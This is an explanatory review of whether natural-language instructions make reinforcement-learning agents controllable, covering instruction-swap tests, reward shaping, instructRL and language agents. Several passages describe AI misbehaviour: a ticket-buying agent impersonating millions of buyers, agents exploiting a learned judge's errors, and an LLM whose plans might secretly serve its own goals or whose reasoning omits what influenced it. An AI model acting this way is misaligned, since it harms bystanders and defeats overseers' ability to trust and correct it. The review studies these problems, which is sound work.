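# Does natural-language instruction make reinforcement-learning agents more controllable by humans?

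## What does it mean for a person to control a learned agent?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The best-known RL agents play board and video games; others steer robots or carry out tasks on a computer. A classical RL agent has one goal, which its designers fix in advance when they write the reward. Since about 2017, many researchers have given agents an instruction in ordinary language, such as "go to the red ball", as a second input alongside their observations. This is attractive because a person with no programming skill could then tell the agent what to do, and tell it something else a minute later.

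Controllability here means how far a person can deliberately bring about, change, limit or stop an agent's behaviour. An agent can be very good at its tasks and still be hard to control. The difference is easy to miss because many experiments report only how often the agent succeeded, without showing whether the instructions contributed to its success.

### A room, some objects and a reward

*Go To Object*, a small game in the Farama Foundation's MiniGrid family of grid worlds, can introduce the vocabulary. The agent stands in a room with coloured keys, balls and boxes. A line of text, the mission, names one of them, for example "go to the red key". The *state* is the agent's situation at a given step. The agent gets only an observation of the state, here a seven-by-seven patch of tiles and the direction it is facing, but RL writers often use one symbol, s, for both. *Reinforcement Learning*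 (2024), a general overview of the field, does this for simplicity.

At each step the agent picks an *action*: turn left, turn right, move forward, or declare itself done. If it declares itself done next to the right object, it earns a *reward* of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that succeeds after 20 earns 0.82, and one that runs out of steps earns nothing. An *episode* is one run from the start until the agent succeeds or runs out of steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this cycle of state, action, reward and next state the central picture of the subject.

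The agent learns a *policy*, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in state s. Training adjusts π to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less than earlier ones. If the reward were always on the red key and the policy never received the mission as input, the agent would learn to go to red keys, and nobody could send it anywhere else without retraining it.

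### Putting the instruction into the policy

A *language-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, ℓ), also takes an instruction ℓ as input. *DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on ambiguity in such policies, writes the reward as r(s, a, ℓ), so the same action in the same state can earn a reward under one instruction but not under another. Training maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, ℓ), where γ discounts later rewards and ℓ is drawn from a distribution of instructions. A single network therefore learns many behaviours, and the instruction determines which one it carries out.

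One way to train it is to reward the agent for fulfilling ℓ. This requires a supply of instructions and a way to check whether the agent has fulfilled them. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018), a training platform built on the same grid worlds, provides instructions in an artificial fragment of English and a program that verifies whether a sequence of actions fulfilled an instruction. But an untrained agent almost never fulfils an instruction, so it almost never receives a reward. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by relabelling episodes. If the instruction was "go to the armor" and the agent reached a blue torch instead, a simulated teacher relabelled the episode as a success at "go to blue torch", and the agent learned from that.

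The other way is imitation, in which people (or a program standing in for them) act under instructions, and training raises the probability π(a | s, ℓ) of the actions they took. This is the natural choice when nobody can write the checker. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Wang and Wu, 2022) uses MiniRTS, a simplified strategy game for which earlier researchers had recorded 63,285 orders from pairs of people playing together. One person typed orders such as "attack" or "retreat", and the other moved the units. The recordings also show the weakness of imitation, since the pairs won only 47.2% of their games, against opponents weaker than the game's default.

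Xu and colleagues combined reinforcement learning (RL) with imitation learning. Their training alternates between an RL phase, in which the agent plays to win without any orders, and an imitation phase, in which it copies recorded human play and the games it has won itself. The agent is rewarded for winning but never for obeying orders, so any obedience it has comes from the imitation phase.

### Words in training and words at run time

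Language can enter at two different points, and a person gets a different kind of influence from each.

Language used during training can shape which policy the agent learns. *Select-to-Act* (2026) describes work in which a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, suggests what to do. Its suggestions serve as a *prior policy*, a reference distribution over actions towards which training pulls the agent. After training, the agent may be a plain policy π(a | s) that takes no instruction as input. In that case, a person who wrote the text influenced the agent only during training, much as someone who writes a reward function does.

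At run time, the instruction ℓ selects among behaviours the policy has already learned. This limit is somewhat loose, because Chan and colleagues report agents that followed instructions they had not seen in training, including some with unfamiliar words. But an instruction cannot produce a skill that training left out entirely.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) draws the nearest published distinction. It separates language-conditional RL, where the problem cannot be stated without language, from language-assisted RL, where text only makes learning easier. This does not quite match the distinction between control during training and control afterwards, because the survey's two categories can overlap and a language-conditional agent receives instructions at both stages. Timing matters more for judging control. If a sentence in the training set-up changed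 the strategy an agent learned, that is evidence about the designer's control, but it does not show whether a user could change the strategy later.

### Five components of control

Control at run time covers several things, which this report divides into five categories to sort the evidence. This is a working division and does not come from the literature.

*Range* is the number of distinct behaviours that words can produce. Counting sentences overstates it. Go To Object has 18 instructions, one for each combination of six colours and three types of object, and about as many behaviours. BabyAI's language allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions, but all of them are built from going to things, picking them up, opening doors and putting one object next to another. Adding more sentences can also reduce success. In a toy experiment, Xie and colleagues assigned up to 512 instruction codes to only ten goal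 squares and trained agents on 1,024 recorded random episodes. With fewer than 16 codes, the agents usually reached the right square. With more codes, each code had fewer training examples and success dropped markedly, and doubling the agent's parameters did not help.

*Dependence* means that the agent's behaviour changes when only the words of its instruction change. This sounds like a minimum requirement for control, but ordinary success rates detect it less reliably than they detect the other requirements.

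*Redirection* means that a new instruction takes effect in the middle of a task, and an agent that allows this is steerable. Many set-ups cannot test redirection. Chan and colleagues, for instance, choose a goal at the start of an episode and keep it fixed until the end. Xu and colleagues let the order change over time, writing it as cₜ, so a player can call a retreat during an attack.

*Restraint* means keeping to limits, stopping when told to, and doing nothing when the instruction gives the agent nothing to do. Go To Object has no instructions that call for restraint. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) show that restraint differs from dependence in *InstructMove*, a benchmark for robot arms. One policy went to a newly named object about as reliably as to the original one, but it still reached for something in all 100 scenes when the testers deleted the instruction.

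*Persistence* means that the other four still hold after further training and in new settings. An agent may follow orders well when its designers test it, but stop when somebody trains it further for a higher score or puts it in a building it has never seen.

An agent can have any one of these properties without the others, so a result about one is not a result about control in general.

### Why a success rate does not measure control

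In another MiniGrid game, Farama Foundation's *Go To Red Blue Ball*, the mission is either "go to the red ball" or "go to the blue ball", and the room always contains exactly one ball that is red or blue. According to the documentation, the level does not require language. An agent can get a perfect score by walking to whichever red or blue ball it sees, without using the instruction.

Most cases are less clear-cut, and an agent can score well while ignoring its mission. In an example with invented numbers, such an agent is tested in 100 rooms, each with a red ball and a blue ball. In 80 of the rooms it picks the right ball from the door colour, because in training a grey door always went with the red ball and a green door with the blue one. In the other 20, the surroundings don't help because both missions were equally common there in training, so the agent goes to the nearer ball and is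 right half the time. Its score is 80 + 10 = 90%.

The tester then leaves every room as it was and swaps "red" and "blue" in the missions. The agent walks to the same balls as before. It fails in all 80 telltale rooms, succeeds in the 10 rooms where it was wrong the first time, and scores 10%. A second agent, by contrast, acts on the mission every time but fails on one walk in ten, whichever ball it is heading for.

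| Agent | Original mission | Exchanged mission | Both missions in the same room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the words | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Follows the words, walks badly | 90% | 90% | 81% |

(The 81% assumes that the walks fail independently of each other.) The two agents score the same on the usual measure, but a person could direct only the second.

Real agents will often fall between these two. Suppose an agent that walks without mistakes follows the mission with probability q and otherwise falls back on the first agent's habits. Its score is 0.9 + 0.1q on the original missions and 0.1 + 0.9q on the exchanged ones. At q = 0.5, it scores 95% and 55%. It ignores the mission half the time, but on the original missions it scores only five points lower than an agent that always follows the mission.

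The same arithmetic explains why training so easily produces agents of the first kind. Write H(ℓ | s) for the uncertainty about the instruction that is left once one has seen the scene, and I(a; ℓ | s) for what the instruction adds to a prediction of the action. Then

I(a; ℓ | s) = H(ℓ | s) − H(ℓ | s, a) ≤ H(ℓ | s).

In the example, H(ℓ | s) is zero bits in 80 rooms and one bit in 20, an average of 0.2 bits, so the instruction can improve the prediction by at most 0.2 bits on average. *APT* (2026) studies vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. It uses this bound to show that a policy without access to the instruction does only marginally worse in training than one with it. It also argues that training will drift towards the policy that doesn't use the instruction because that policy is simpler. This argument is plausible,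 but it is a claim about how optimisation behaves and does not follow from the bound.

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit and traces it to how people gather robot data. An operator repeats one task in a fixed scene, so the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet" when a cabinet is in view. Both papers study imitation, but an agent rewarded for fulfilling ℓ has just as weak an incentive to attend to the words, since the first agent in the table could gain at most ten points by learning to do so.

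Driving is an extreme case because a car's log records each scene only once, with the one action the driver took. *Cartender* (2026) points out that a policy that ignores instructions and a policy that obeys them regardless of what the road allows fit such logs equally well. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two policies. It would help to have language that, in *CAST*'s (2025) formulation, still correlates with the action after accounting for the observation.

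### The instruction-swap test

An evaluation can address this by deliberately doing what the tester did in the 100 rooms, which is to keep the scene fixed, change or remove the instruction, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The result is only informative if the scene gives the agent a choice. Zhao and colleagues therefore require each test episode to have at least two plausible and physically possible goals, only one of which matches the instruction ℓ.

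Skill also has to be measured separately from responsiveness. A robot that reaches for the right cup and drops it has still responded to the instruction, so Zhao and colleagues score reaching and lifting separately. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as "faithful" if the robot did what the new instruction asked and as "biased" if it carried out the task it had learned for that scene. One widely used model succeeded in 96.9% of runs on its familiar tasks but 13.2% on swapped ones. *Cartender* uses a stricter score, giving credit only when the policy fulfils both instructions of a same-scene pair (last column of the table above). *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) builds such pairs for training, so that a robot policy cannot succeed by relying on the picture alone.

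For a person to have control, the agent must follow the new instruction when the instruction changes. A change in behaviour alone is not enough, because random words might disrupt the agent, which would look like dependence on the instruction without giving anyone control. If only the wording changes, as when "fetch the red ball" replaces "get the red ball", behaviour should stay the same.

When agents are rewarded for winning a game, a more controllable agent can score worse. Two of the policies that Xu and colleagues trained won almost equally often without orders, in 57.5% and 57.8% of games. Under random orders, the first still won 53.3% of games, but the second won only 29.8%. The researchers wanted the second policy because it was carrying out bad orders. To check that it was not merely confused, they also told it at the start of a game to build particular army units and counted how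 often it did.

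## Why might language give finer control than rewards or demonstrations?

Xu and colleagues could ask their agent for a particular army unit with a short order. To get the same unit with a reward, they would have had to write a program that recognises it and then retrain the agent, while demonstrations would have required someone to play games and build it. More generally, according to *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning* (2018), people must engineer reward functions by hand, which is hard when the agent sees only raw images, and demonstrations require a person who can do the task.

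Language instructions seem to avoid both problems. Researchers give several reasons to expect finer control from them, and each reason depends on a different assumption about the agent.

### Words combine

Four verbs, five colours and five object names can be combined into 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 commands of the form "push the green box". Each colour word occurs in 20 of these commands, so an agent could learn "green" from a few of them and apply it in the others. Someone using rewards would need a separate reward for each of the 100 tasks.

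The saving is real only if the agent generalises to combinations absent from its training. Five commands can include all 14 words, but if "red" always appears with "key" and "blue" with "ball", the agent cannot tell whether "red" refers to the colour or to the shape of a key, and it has no basis for carrying out "push the red ball". Designers can vary the combinations in training or build the agent so that a word contributes the same meaning in every command. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* describes an agent whose designers forced its internal representations of instructions to respect analogies, so that "visit X" relates to "visit Y" as "pick up X" relates to "pick up Y".

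More depends on this assumption when commands are longer. Adding eight compass directions would allow commands like "push the green box north of the red ball". There would be 4 × 25 × 8 × 25 = 20,000 of these, built from 22 words, and training an agent on 1,000 of them would cover 5%.

This kind of control does not require ordinary language. Three drop-down menus with four, five and five entries would give the same 100 commands, and the survey notes that most of the work it covers used artificial sentences from simple grammars. People already know ordinary language, though, and can use it to ask for things the designers did not put on a menu.

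### How much a sentence tells the agent

Picking one command out of 100 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information. A person who could only say which of two behaviours they preferred would need at least seven answers to single out the same goal, because each answer carries at most one bit. A reward for success or failure also carries at most one bit per episode, and far less when success is rare, averaging about 0.08 bits if the agent succeeds once in 100 episodes.

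Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2021), add that a reward only evaluates what the agent has already done. An agent in a bad position cannot find out from a reward that there is a blue key up and to the right, but it can from the instruction "move towards the blue key".

These figures hold only if the listener can already tell the 100 commands apart. They also don't reflect how much a sentence leaves out. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) gives the example "Jump over the snake", which doesn't mention that the agent may first have to walk up to the snake. People may also word the same instruction differently, saying "hop" instead of "jump", or naming the final goal instead of listing the moves.

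People fill such gaps from common knowledge, so short instructions work between them. An agent can fill the gaps in ways the person didn't want. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) describes an agent that is asked to buy a ticket and poses as millions of buyers from different addresses, crowding out everyone else. The agent understands what a ticket is and is trying to comply, but the person never said which ways of getting a ticket were unacceptable and probably never thought of this one.

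A person can correct one instruction with another, provided the agent accepts new instructions during a task and the person notices the problem in time.

### People without technical training

Goyal and colleagues collected their instructions from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers watched three-second clips of a video game and wrote what they would tell a friend to do. Some of the instructions were poor ("ladder dwon and running this away"), but the researchers got a useful training signal without correcting the spelling.

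Lay people needed more help writing instructions for a crafting game in *Ask Your Humans* (Chen, Gupta and Marino, 2020). Some wrote too few instructions, and others wrote instructions that were too detailed, such as "press left". The researchers showed them an example based on a stir-fry recipe, and the interface made them redo a game level if their instructions were too detailed or not detailed enough.

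Language instruction also requires expert work. Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, hoped for robots that "any human, not just an expert programmer" could instruct. Before their game agent could use a sentence like "climb down the ladder", they had to write code that located objects on the screen and use it to label 15,000 frames. This work provides the *grounding*, the learned link between words and the objects, states and actions they refer to. Language saves expert labour when people can give many later instructions using the same grounding. For a single task, a hand-written reward may well take less work.

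### Leaving the interpretation to a language model

A pretrained language model could supply much of the missing common knowledge. Hill and colleagues, for instance, trained an agent on template commands passed through such a model, and the agent could then follow commands that people phrased in their own words.

Nicholas, a contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, commented that using language instructions partly shifts the alignment problem (getting an AI system to do what people want) from the agent to the language model, which now has to work out what people mean. He saw this as an advantage because developers can test a separately trained language model before using it to train an agent. But even a model that interprets instructions perfectly wouldn't help someone who asks for the wrong thing, as King Midas did. Nicholas also doubted that sentences hold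 enough information to convey complex preferences, and noted that language models are hard to inspect and contain harmful biases.

Testing the language model separately is useful, but it leaves the agent untested. The model might interpret every command correctly while the agent attached to it ignores the commands.

*Natural language alignment*, an essay about instructing much more capable future systems, reports that safety researchers nearly always ask how a short command could contain enough information to align such a system. The essay answers that the command only has to be a starting point, and the rest comes from the model's training text and its own reasoning. This is a reasonable account of where the information could come from, but a less convincing account of control, because the person no longer chooses how the model fills in the details. One commenter, who favours the approach,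 expects that a system told to help humans flourish will at some point decide that certain AIs count as human.

### Understanding a command and obeying it

A system can interpret a command correctly and still do something else. A common way to connect interpretation to behaviour is to reward the agent when a learned model classifies the instruction as fulfilled. The agent then learns to get that classification, which may not require fulfilling the instruction. A commenter on *Natural language alignment* warns that if designers combine a language model with other components in the obvious way, those components will exploit the language model's errors. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

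A small error rate in the judge gives little protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can bring about 1,000 different outcomes, of which five fulfil the command. The judge approves all five but also wrongly approves ten of the other 995, so it classifies 99% of outcomes correctly. An agent that seeks approval and is equally likely to reach any of the 15 approved outcomes fulfils the command one time in three. If the ten false successes are easier to reach, it does worse, and further training makes it better at reaching them.

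The judge therefore has to be accurate on the outcomes the agent will seek out. Kaplan and colleagues checked their judge on a separate playthrough by a human and found almost no errors. That is good evidence that the judge is accurate in ordinary play, but people playing normally don't visit the odd positions an agent may discover while searching for reward.

A very good interpreter may also understand that nobody wants a request taken to extremes, but this helps only if the agent acts on that understanding. An agent rewarded for approval has no reason to do so when the judge approves of something else.

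### Goals that people can read

Two philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, make the most ambitious case for language as a means of control. They discuss *language agents*, programs that call an LLM repeatedly and keep their goals, beliefs and plans as English text in a file. In their example, researchers filled a simulated village with such agents, and one agent spent a day campaigning for local office because its file contained that goal.

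Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design removes or reduces three familiar problems with RL. The first is that a reward may not express what its author wanted. In an experiment they cite, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent would receive the instruction "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", which its LLM would not interpret as a request to flip the red brick.

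They also argue that language can distinguish between goals that fit the same training examples. An agent rewarded only for reaching a yellow diagonal line cannot learn from those rewards whether the goal is the colour or the shape. When other researchers offered such an agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it tended to choose the gem. A person can tell a language agent whether colour or shape matters.

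Lastly, people can read the file to see the agent's goal and plans. A weaker AI system could also screen the plans automatically and block dangerous ones.

The argument about colour and shape is the strongest of the three for fine control, because a sentence can distinguish the two where a finite set of rewarded examples may not. It assumes that the agent follows the sentence. A policy that learned its language from scenes in which yellow things were always diagonal lines would be no better off, since it would treat "yellow" and "diagonal" as interchangeable. A language agent has an advantage here because its LLM learned these words from a vast amount of other text.

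Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents should lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe from loss of control by about a factor of ten. Their worked examples start from another author's estimate of roughly 10% and arrive at 0.05% or 1.9%, depending on the reduction they assume at each step. These reductions are illustrative, so the results show how much the argument would lower the estimate if it were correct, but are not evidence that it is.

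One objection they consider is that language agents may be worse than RL agents at tasks that need practice, which would give developers a reason to keep using RL. They suggest a mixed design, with RL modules for narrow skills. That seems sensible, but those modules would still have the problems of RL.

A more basic objection is that the LLM might have goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the LLM that it is driving an agent, that the LLM's weights do not change while the agent operates, and that any long-term scheme would have to be stored in memory that people can read. This reply depends on those conditions, so it does not cover an agent whose developers tell the LLM about its role or train it further on the results of its actions.

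There is also evidence that an LLM's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer hinted at in the prompt but did not mention the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents would not receive such prompts, and report that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But an agent that reads web pages or messages will encounter plenty of text that favours one answer. One can test whether a stored goal governs behaviour by applying the instruction-swap test to it, that is, by editing the file and watching what the agent does.

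### Faster learning in Montezuma's Revenge

Much of the early experimental work on language in RL tested whether words help an agent learn, rather than whether they make it easier to control. *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, was a natural test because the player scores no points until they have climbed down ladders, jumped to a rope, got past a rolling skull and picked up a key. Kaplan and colleagues trained a standard RL agent on the game for more than 200 million frames, and it still scored zero.

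The agent received a list of instructions for each room, beginning with "Climb down the ladder" and "Jump to the rope". In the first stage of training, a network learned to detect whether a sentence described a pair of consecutive frames. In the second, the agent played the game with the current instruction as an additional input. Whenever the network classified the instruction as complete, the agent received a small extra reward and moved on to the next one.

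After 10 million frames the agent scored 500, while the best of the seven other methods in Kaplan and colleagues' comparison scored 76.4. After 60 million frames it reached 3,500, against 2,500 for the top entry on a public leaderboard. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not equal, since no other agent had instructions to help it. An agent that earned bonus rewards for exploring had also reached 6,600 without language, though it took 100 million frames.

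Most of the early gain seems to come from having rewards along the way, which a list of coordinates can also provide. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers rewarded the agent simply for reaching locations they had marked by hand, and it achieved a mean score of 400. The advantage of sentences was that one phrase could serve in several rooms. When the researchers left the second room out of the judge's training data, the judge's error rate there stayed very low.

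The experiment provides little evidence about control at run time. The agent takes an instruction as input, but the instructions and their order never changed, so the agent's position and whether it had the key would usually indicate which instruction came next. An agent that ignored the text could have scored about as well, and only an instruction-swap test would show whether this agent used it.

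### Rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Goyal and colleagues used the same game, but language had even less influence over their finished agent. Their method is a form of *reward shaping*, which gives an agent extra rewards for progress so that it doesn't have to find the goal by luck. They trained a network on 6,870 descriptions of game clips to estimate whether a sentence matched a set of actions. Besides the sentence, the network received only the proportion of each action, such as 40% "left" and 10% "jump", without the order of the actions or the picture.

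Call this mix of actions at step t fₜ. The network gives a probability that the sentence and the mix are related and a probability that they are not, and φ(fₜ) is the first minus the second. The extra reward is

R_lang(fₜ) = γφ(fₜ) − φ(fₜ₋₁),

where γ is the usual discount on later rewards. The agent gains when its actions come to match the sentence better and loses when they match it less well.

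The researchers set 15 tasks, each with a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed place, and collected three descriptions of each from Mechanical Turk workers. Over 500,000 steps of training, agents with the language reward completed 1,529 episodes on average, compared with 903 for agents without it. That is 69% more, although the paper reports 60%. Language significantly sped up learning on 11 tasks, made no significant difference on three and slowed it on one. The word "jump" often caused problems because players usually press jump together with a direction, which made it difficult for the network to match the word to an action.

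The wording of the task descriptions affected the training signal. Two of the three descriptions of one task mentioned going down a ladder. The language reward correlated positively with the "down" action under those two (0.16 and 0.36) and negatively under the third (−0.63).

They did not affect what counted as success, and this was by design. If one adds up the extra rewards over T steps with the usual discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

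γᵀφ(f_T) − φ(f₀).

As T grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, and the second is the same whatever the agent does. Goyal and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal without the language reward is still optimal with it. This protects the agent from bad descriptions, but it also means that a person who described a different route or goal would not change which behaviour is best, only how soon the agent is likely to find it. An agent that stops training early could still end up with a different policy. The survey accordingly places this kind of work closer to language-assisted than to language-conditional RL.

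The network did not take the screen as input, so people also could not guide it with words for objects, as in "go towards the ladder" or "avoid the skulls". The researchers suspect the method worked anyway because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction.

### New tasks and self-written instructions

Chen and colleagues' work is more directly relevant to the argument that words combine. Their agent moves around a five-by-five grid, gathers tools and materials, and crafts items such as iron ingots and cobblestone stairs. Workers played 5,601 games covering 14 of these items and typed an instruction before each stage. The agent learned from the recordings to write its own instructions and then follow them. The researchers then trained it further by RL, rewarding it only for finishing the item.

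The test used 35 crafts, such as a cobblestone ingot, for which the agent had received neither demonstrations nor rewards. The agent succeeded in 69% of games on average, compared with 55% for an agent that had the same demonstrations and RL training but no language. On the two-step crafts, the figures were 98% and 81%. Two other agents had an extra network in place of the language component, one trained to reconstruct the game state and the other to predict it. They succeeded in 30% and 22% of games, so the benefit probably did not come from the extra network alone.

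The researchers later corrected a bug that had made the paper under-report the results of agents trained by imitation alone on the 14 familiar crafts. The corrected figures for agents with language are about 40% on one-step crafts, up from the 18–19% first reported, and about 15%, 5% and 0% on crafts with two, three and five steps. Chen and colleagues say that their conclusions stand. The correction doesn't cover the 69% to 55% comparison, because both of those agents also had RL training.

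A person could name a new item and often get it, which is some evidence of range, but the agent without language also accepted the name of an item and often made it. The language component added a better way of dividing the job into steps, which the agent wrote at test time without human input. A person could read these steps, which is useful for supervision. The success rates don't show whether the agent would have changed course if somebody had replaced "grab the pickaxe" with "grab the key".

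Before starting RL, the researchers also had to freeze the part of the network that wrote the instructions. When they trained that part with RL too, its wording became distorted because the reward didn't require human language.

### Advice that the final agent no longer needs

Watkins and colleagues have a person direct the agent temporarily. They first reward an agent for following simple advice as well as for completing tasks. It learns a policy q(a | s, τ, c), where τ is the task and c the advice. A coach then guides this policy through a new task, and the researchers train a second policy, π(a | s, τ), to imitate the resulting behaviour without the advice. They call this second step *advice distillation*. In a variant, the coach comments on recorded attempts instead of watching in real time.

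Watkins and colleagues report that agents given advice learned new tasks with 20 times less human supervision than a simple RL method needed. This supports the claim that advice is more informative than reward. It is weaker evidence for language in particular, because the advice in the two maze environments consisted of directions and coordinates, and only some of the advice in the BabyAI grid world was in words, such as "Open the blue door".

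During coaching, a person can steer the agent while it acts, because training rewards it for following advice and it can respond to new advice along the way. The policy that the researchers finally evaluate has no input for advice, because they wanted an agent that works unsupervised. A user can still choose that agent's task but cannot tell it to take another route. Designers who wanted to keep the coach's influence could deploy q instead.

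## Can an instruction decide which strategy an agent learns?

The coach in Watkins and colleagues' experiments guided an agent through its task piece by piece. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) instead tried to influence an agent with a sentence or two written before training began. Their method, instructRL, is for games in which an agent has a partner and several strategies earn about the same score. The instruction is meant to determine which strategy the agent learns.

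### Many good strategies, few of them natural

Hu and Sadigh illustrate the problem with a game they call Say-Select. Alice and Bob have five numbered balls, some worth +1 and the others −1. Only Alice can see the values. On each turn she says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. Any ball Bob takes goes back on the table, now worth −1.

Alice and Bob can get a perfect score with any of the 5! = 120 ways to assign five words to five balls, provided that both have learned the same one. For example, "three" could mean ball 5. Most people would expect it to mean ball 3, and might guess that Alice repeats a number when no good balls are left, but the reward doesn't favour this natural code. Two RL agents that train together may therefore settle on any of the 120. If they settle on a different one, a person who then takes Alice's place will find Bob baffling, even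 though he played perfectly with his old partner.

A popular alternative is to train an agent with many different partners so that it can adapt to a new one. Hu and Sadigh object that producing enough partners takes a lot of computation, and that the agent must still spend many games working out which code a person is using. During those games, the person may also be changing their code to suit the agent. In ordinary life, people would agree on a code beforehand.

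### From a sentence to a prior policy

In instructRL, the designer writes an instruction that stays fixed throughout training. At each step, simple programs turn the agent's observation and its available actions into text. An LLM rates how well each action fits the instruction and the observation, and a softmax converts the ratings into probabilities. These probabilities form the prior policy, p_LLM(a | τ), where τ is what the agent has observed and done so far.

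In Say-Select, Bob's instruction was "I should select the same number as my partner". The LLM was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The text of each observation gave the last number Alice had said. The resulting prior could not play the game by itself because it did not indicate when to stop, so Bob had to learn that from the reward.

Hu and Sadigh combined the prior with two standard RL algorithms. In the first, Q-learning, the agent learns Q(τ, a), an estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a now. An ordinary Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest Q, apart from some random exploration. The instructed version, instructQ, picks the action with the highest value of

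Q(τ, a) + λ log p_LLM(a | τ),

where λ sets the weight of the instruction. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

rₜ + γQ(τₜ₊₁, a′),

where a′ is the action that maximises Q(τₜ₊₁, a) + λ log p_LLM(a | τₜ₊₁). The prior influences which action the agent takes, but the agent earns no reward for obeying. Q still estimates only the rewards of the game.

The second algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy directly. Here Hu and Sadigh penalise the agent for departing from the prior, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

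KL(π ‖ p_LLM) = Σₐ π(a | τ) log [π(a | τ) / p_LLM(a | τ)].

This is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The agent should therefore maximise

J(θ) = E[R(τ)] − λ KL(π_θ ‖ p_LLM),

where R(τ) is the total reward of a game and θ stands for the policy's parameters. The paper prints a plus sign in this objective, which would reward the agent for moving away from the instruction. It is probably a slip, because the paper also gives a loss function, which training minimises, and there the plus sign is correct. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2024), which also trains a policy towards an LLM's suggestions, subtracts the KL term in the objective it maximises.

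The two versions are closely related. For a single decision, the policy that maximises expected Q minus λ times the KL divergence is

π(a) ∝ p_LLM(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) = exp([Q(a) + λ log p_LLM(a)]/λ).

Its most probable action is the one that instructQ would choose.

### How much the instruction weighs

Suppose that λ is 0.25, as in Say-Select, and that the prior gives one action a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1. The instruction then gives the first action an advantage of

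0.25 × (ln 0.6 − ln 0.1) = 0.25 × ln 6 ≈ 0.45.

If both actions have a Q of 1, their totals are about 0.87 and 0.42, so the agent takes the first, which fits the instruction. If the first has a Q of 0 and the second a Q of 1, the totals are about −0.13 and 0.42, so the agent takes the second.

In general, the instruction determines which strategy the agent learns only when the difference in expected reward is smaller than λ times the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. To overcome a difference of 1 at this λ, the LLM would have to rate one action about 55 times as probable as the other. The instruction therefore affects the choice only between strategies of nearly equal value.

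A designer could give the instruction more weight by increasing λ. At λ = 1, the same prior would add 1.79, which outweighs the difference of 1. But the agent would then also follow the LLM on matters it cannot judge, such as when to stop in Say-Select.

### Say-Select

Hu and Sadigh gave the instruction only to Bob and trained Alice by ordinary Q-learning. In all ten runs, which differed only in random seed, the pair learned the instructed convention. Bob took the ball Alice named, and the agents worked out by themselves that a repeated number meant he should stop. Without the instruction, pairs also learned to play perfectly, but with arbitrary codes that differed from run to run.

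The instruction probably matters most at the start. Alice's first numbers are random, so every ball is an equally good guess for Bob. The prior makes him more likely to pick the ball she named. Alice then earns more by naming good balls, and from that point the reward also reinforces the instructed code.

Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, repeated the experiment and again found that instructed agents reached the natural convention. Sadigh is a co-author, so the replication isn't independent, but the paper also tests a wrong instruction. The researchers fixed Alice to a random code, in which "one" might mean ball 3, and still told Bob to select the number she said. Bob eventually learned her code, but he took longer than an agent without an instruction, and the delay was greater at higher λ. This is expected from the arithmetic, because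 a wrong ball scores two points less than a right one. Bob's adaptation protects the team from a mistaken instruction, but it also means that someone who insisted on the natural code would not get it.

Srivastava and colleagues also had agents produce their own instructions. An LLM compared high-scoring and low-scoring games and wrote a rule to explain the difference, and that rule became the instruction for the next round of training. These agents also reached the natural convention, without being told to. Even rules written from deliberately mislabelled games brought agents closer to the natural convention than no rule did. So some of the effect in Say-Select may come from an LLM's general tendency to match "three" with 3, regardless of the instruction. A better test would use two instructions that describe opposite conventions.

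### Two ways to hint in Hanabi

Hu and Sadigh ran such a test in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. The team tries to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use up a hint token to tell their partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or rank. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

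Hints are scarce, and they can mean either "play this card" or "keep this card, because it's the last copy". Experienced players often use colour hints to mean "play" and rank hints to mean "keep", but the opposite convention is just as reasonable. One of Hu and Sadigh's instructions told the agent to play cards whose colour its partner had hinted, and said it could otherwise give a colour hint itself. The other instruction was the same, but with "colour" and "rank" swapped. The game, the algorithm and the starting point stayed the same, so this is an instruction-swap test of training.

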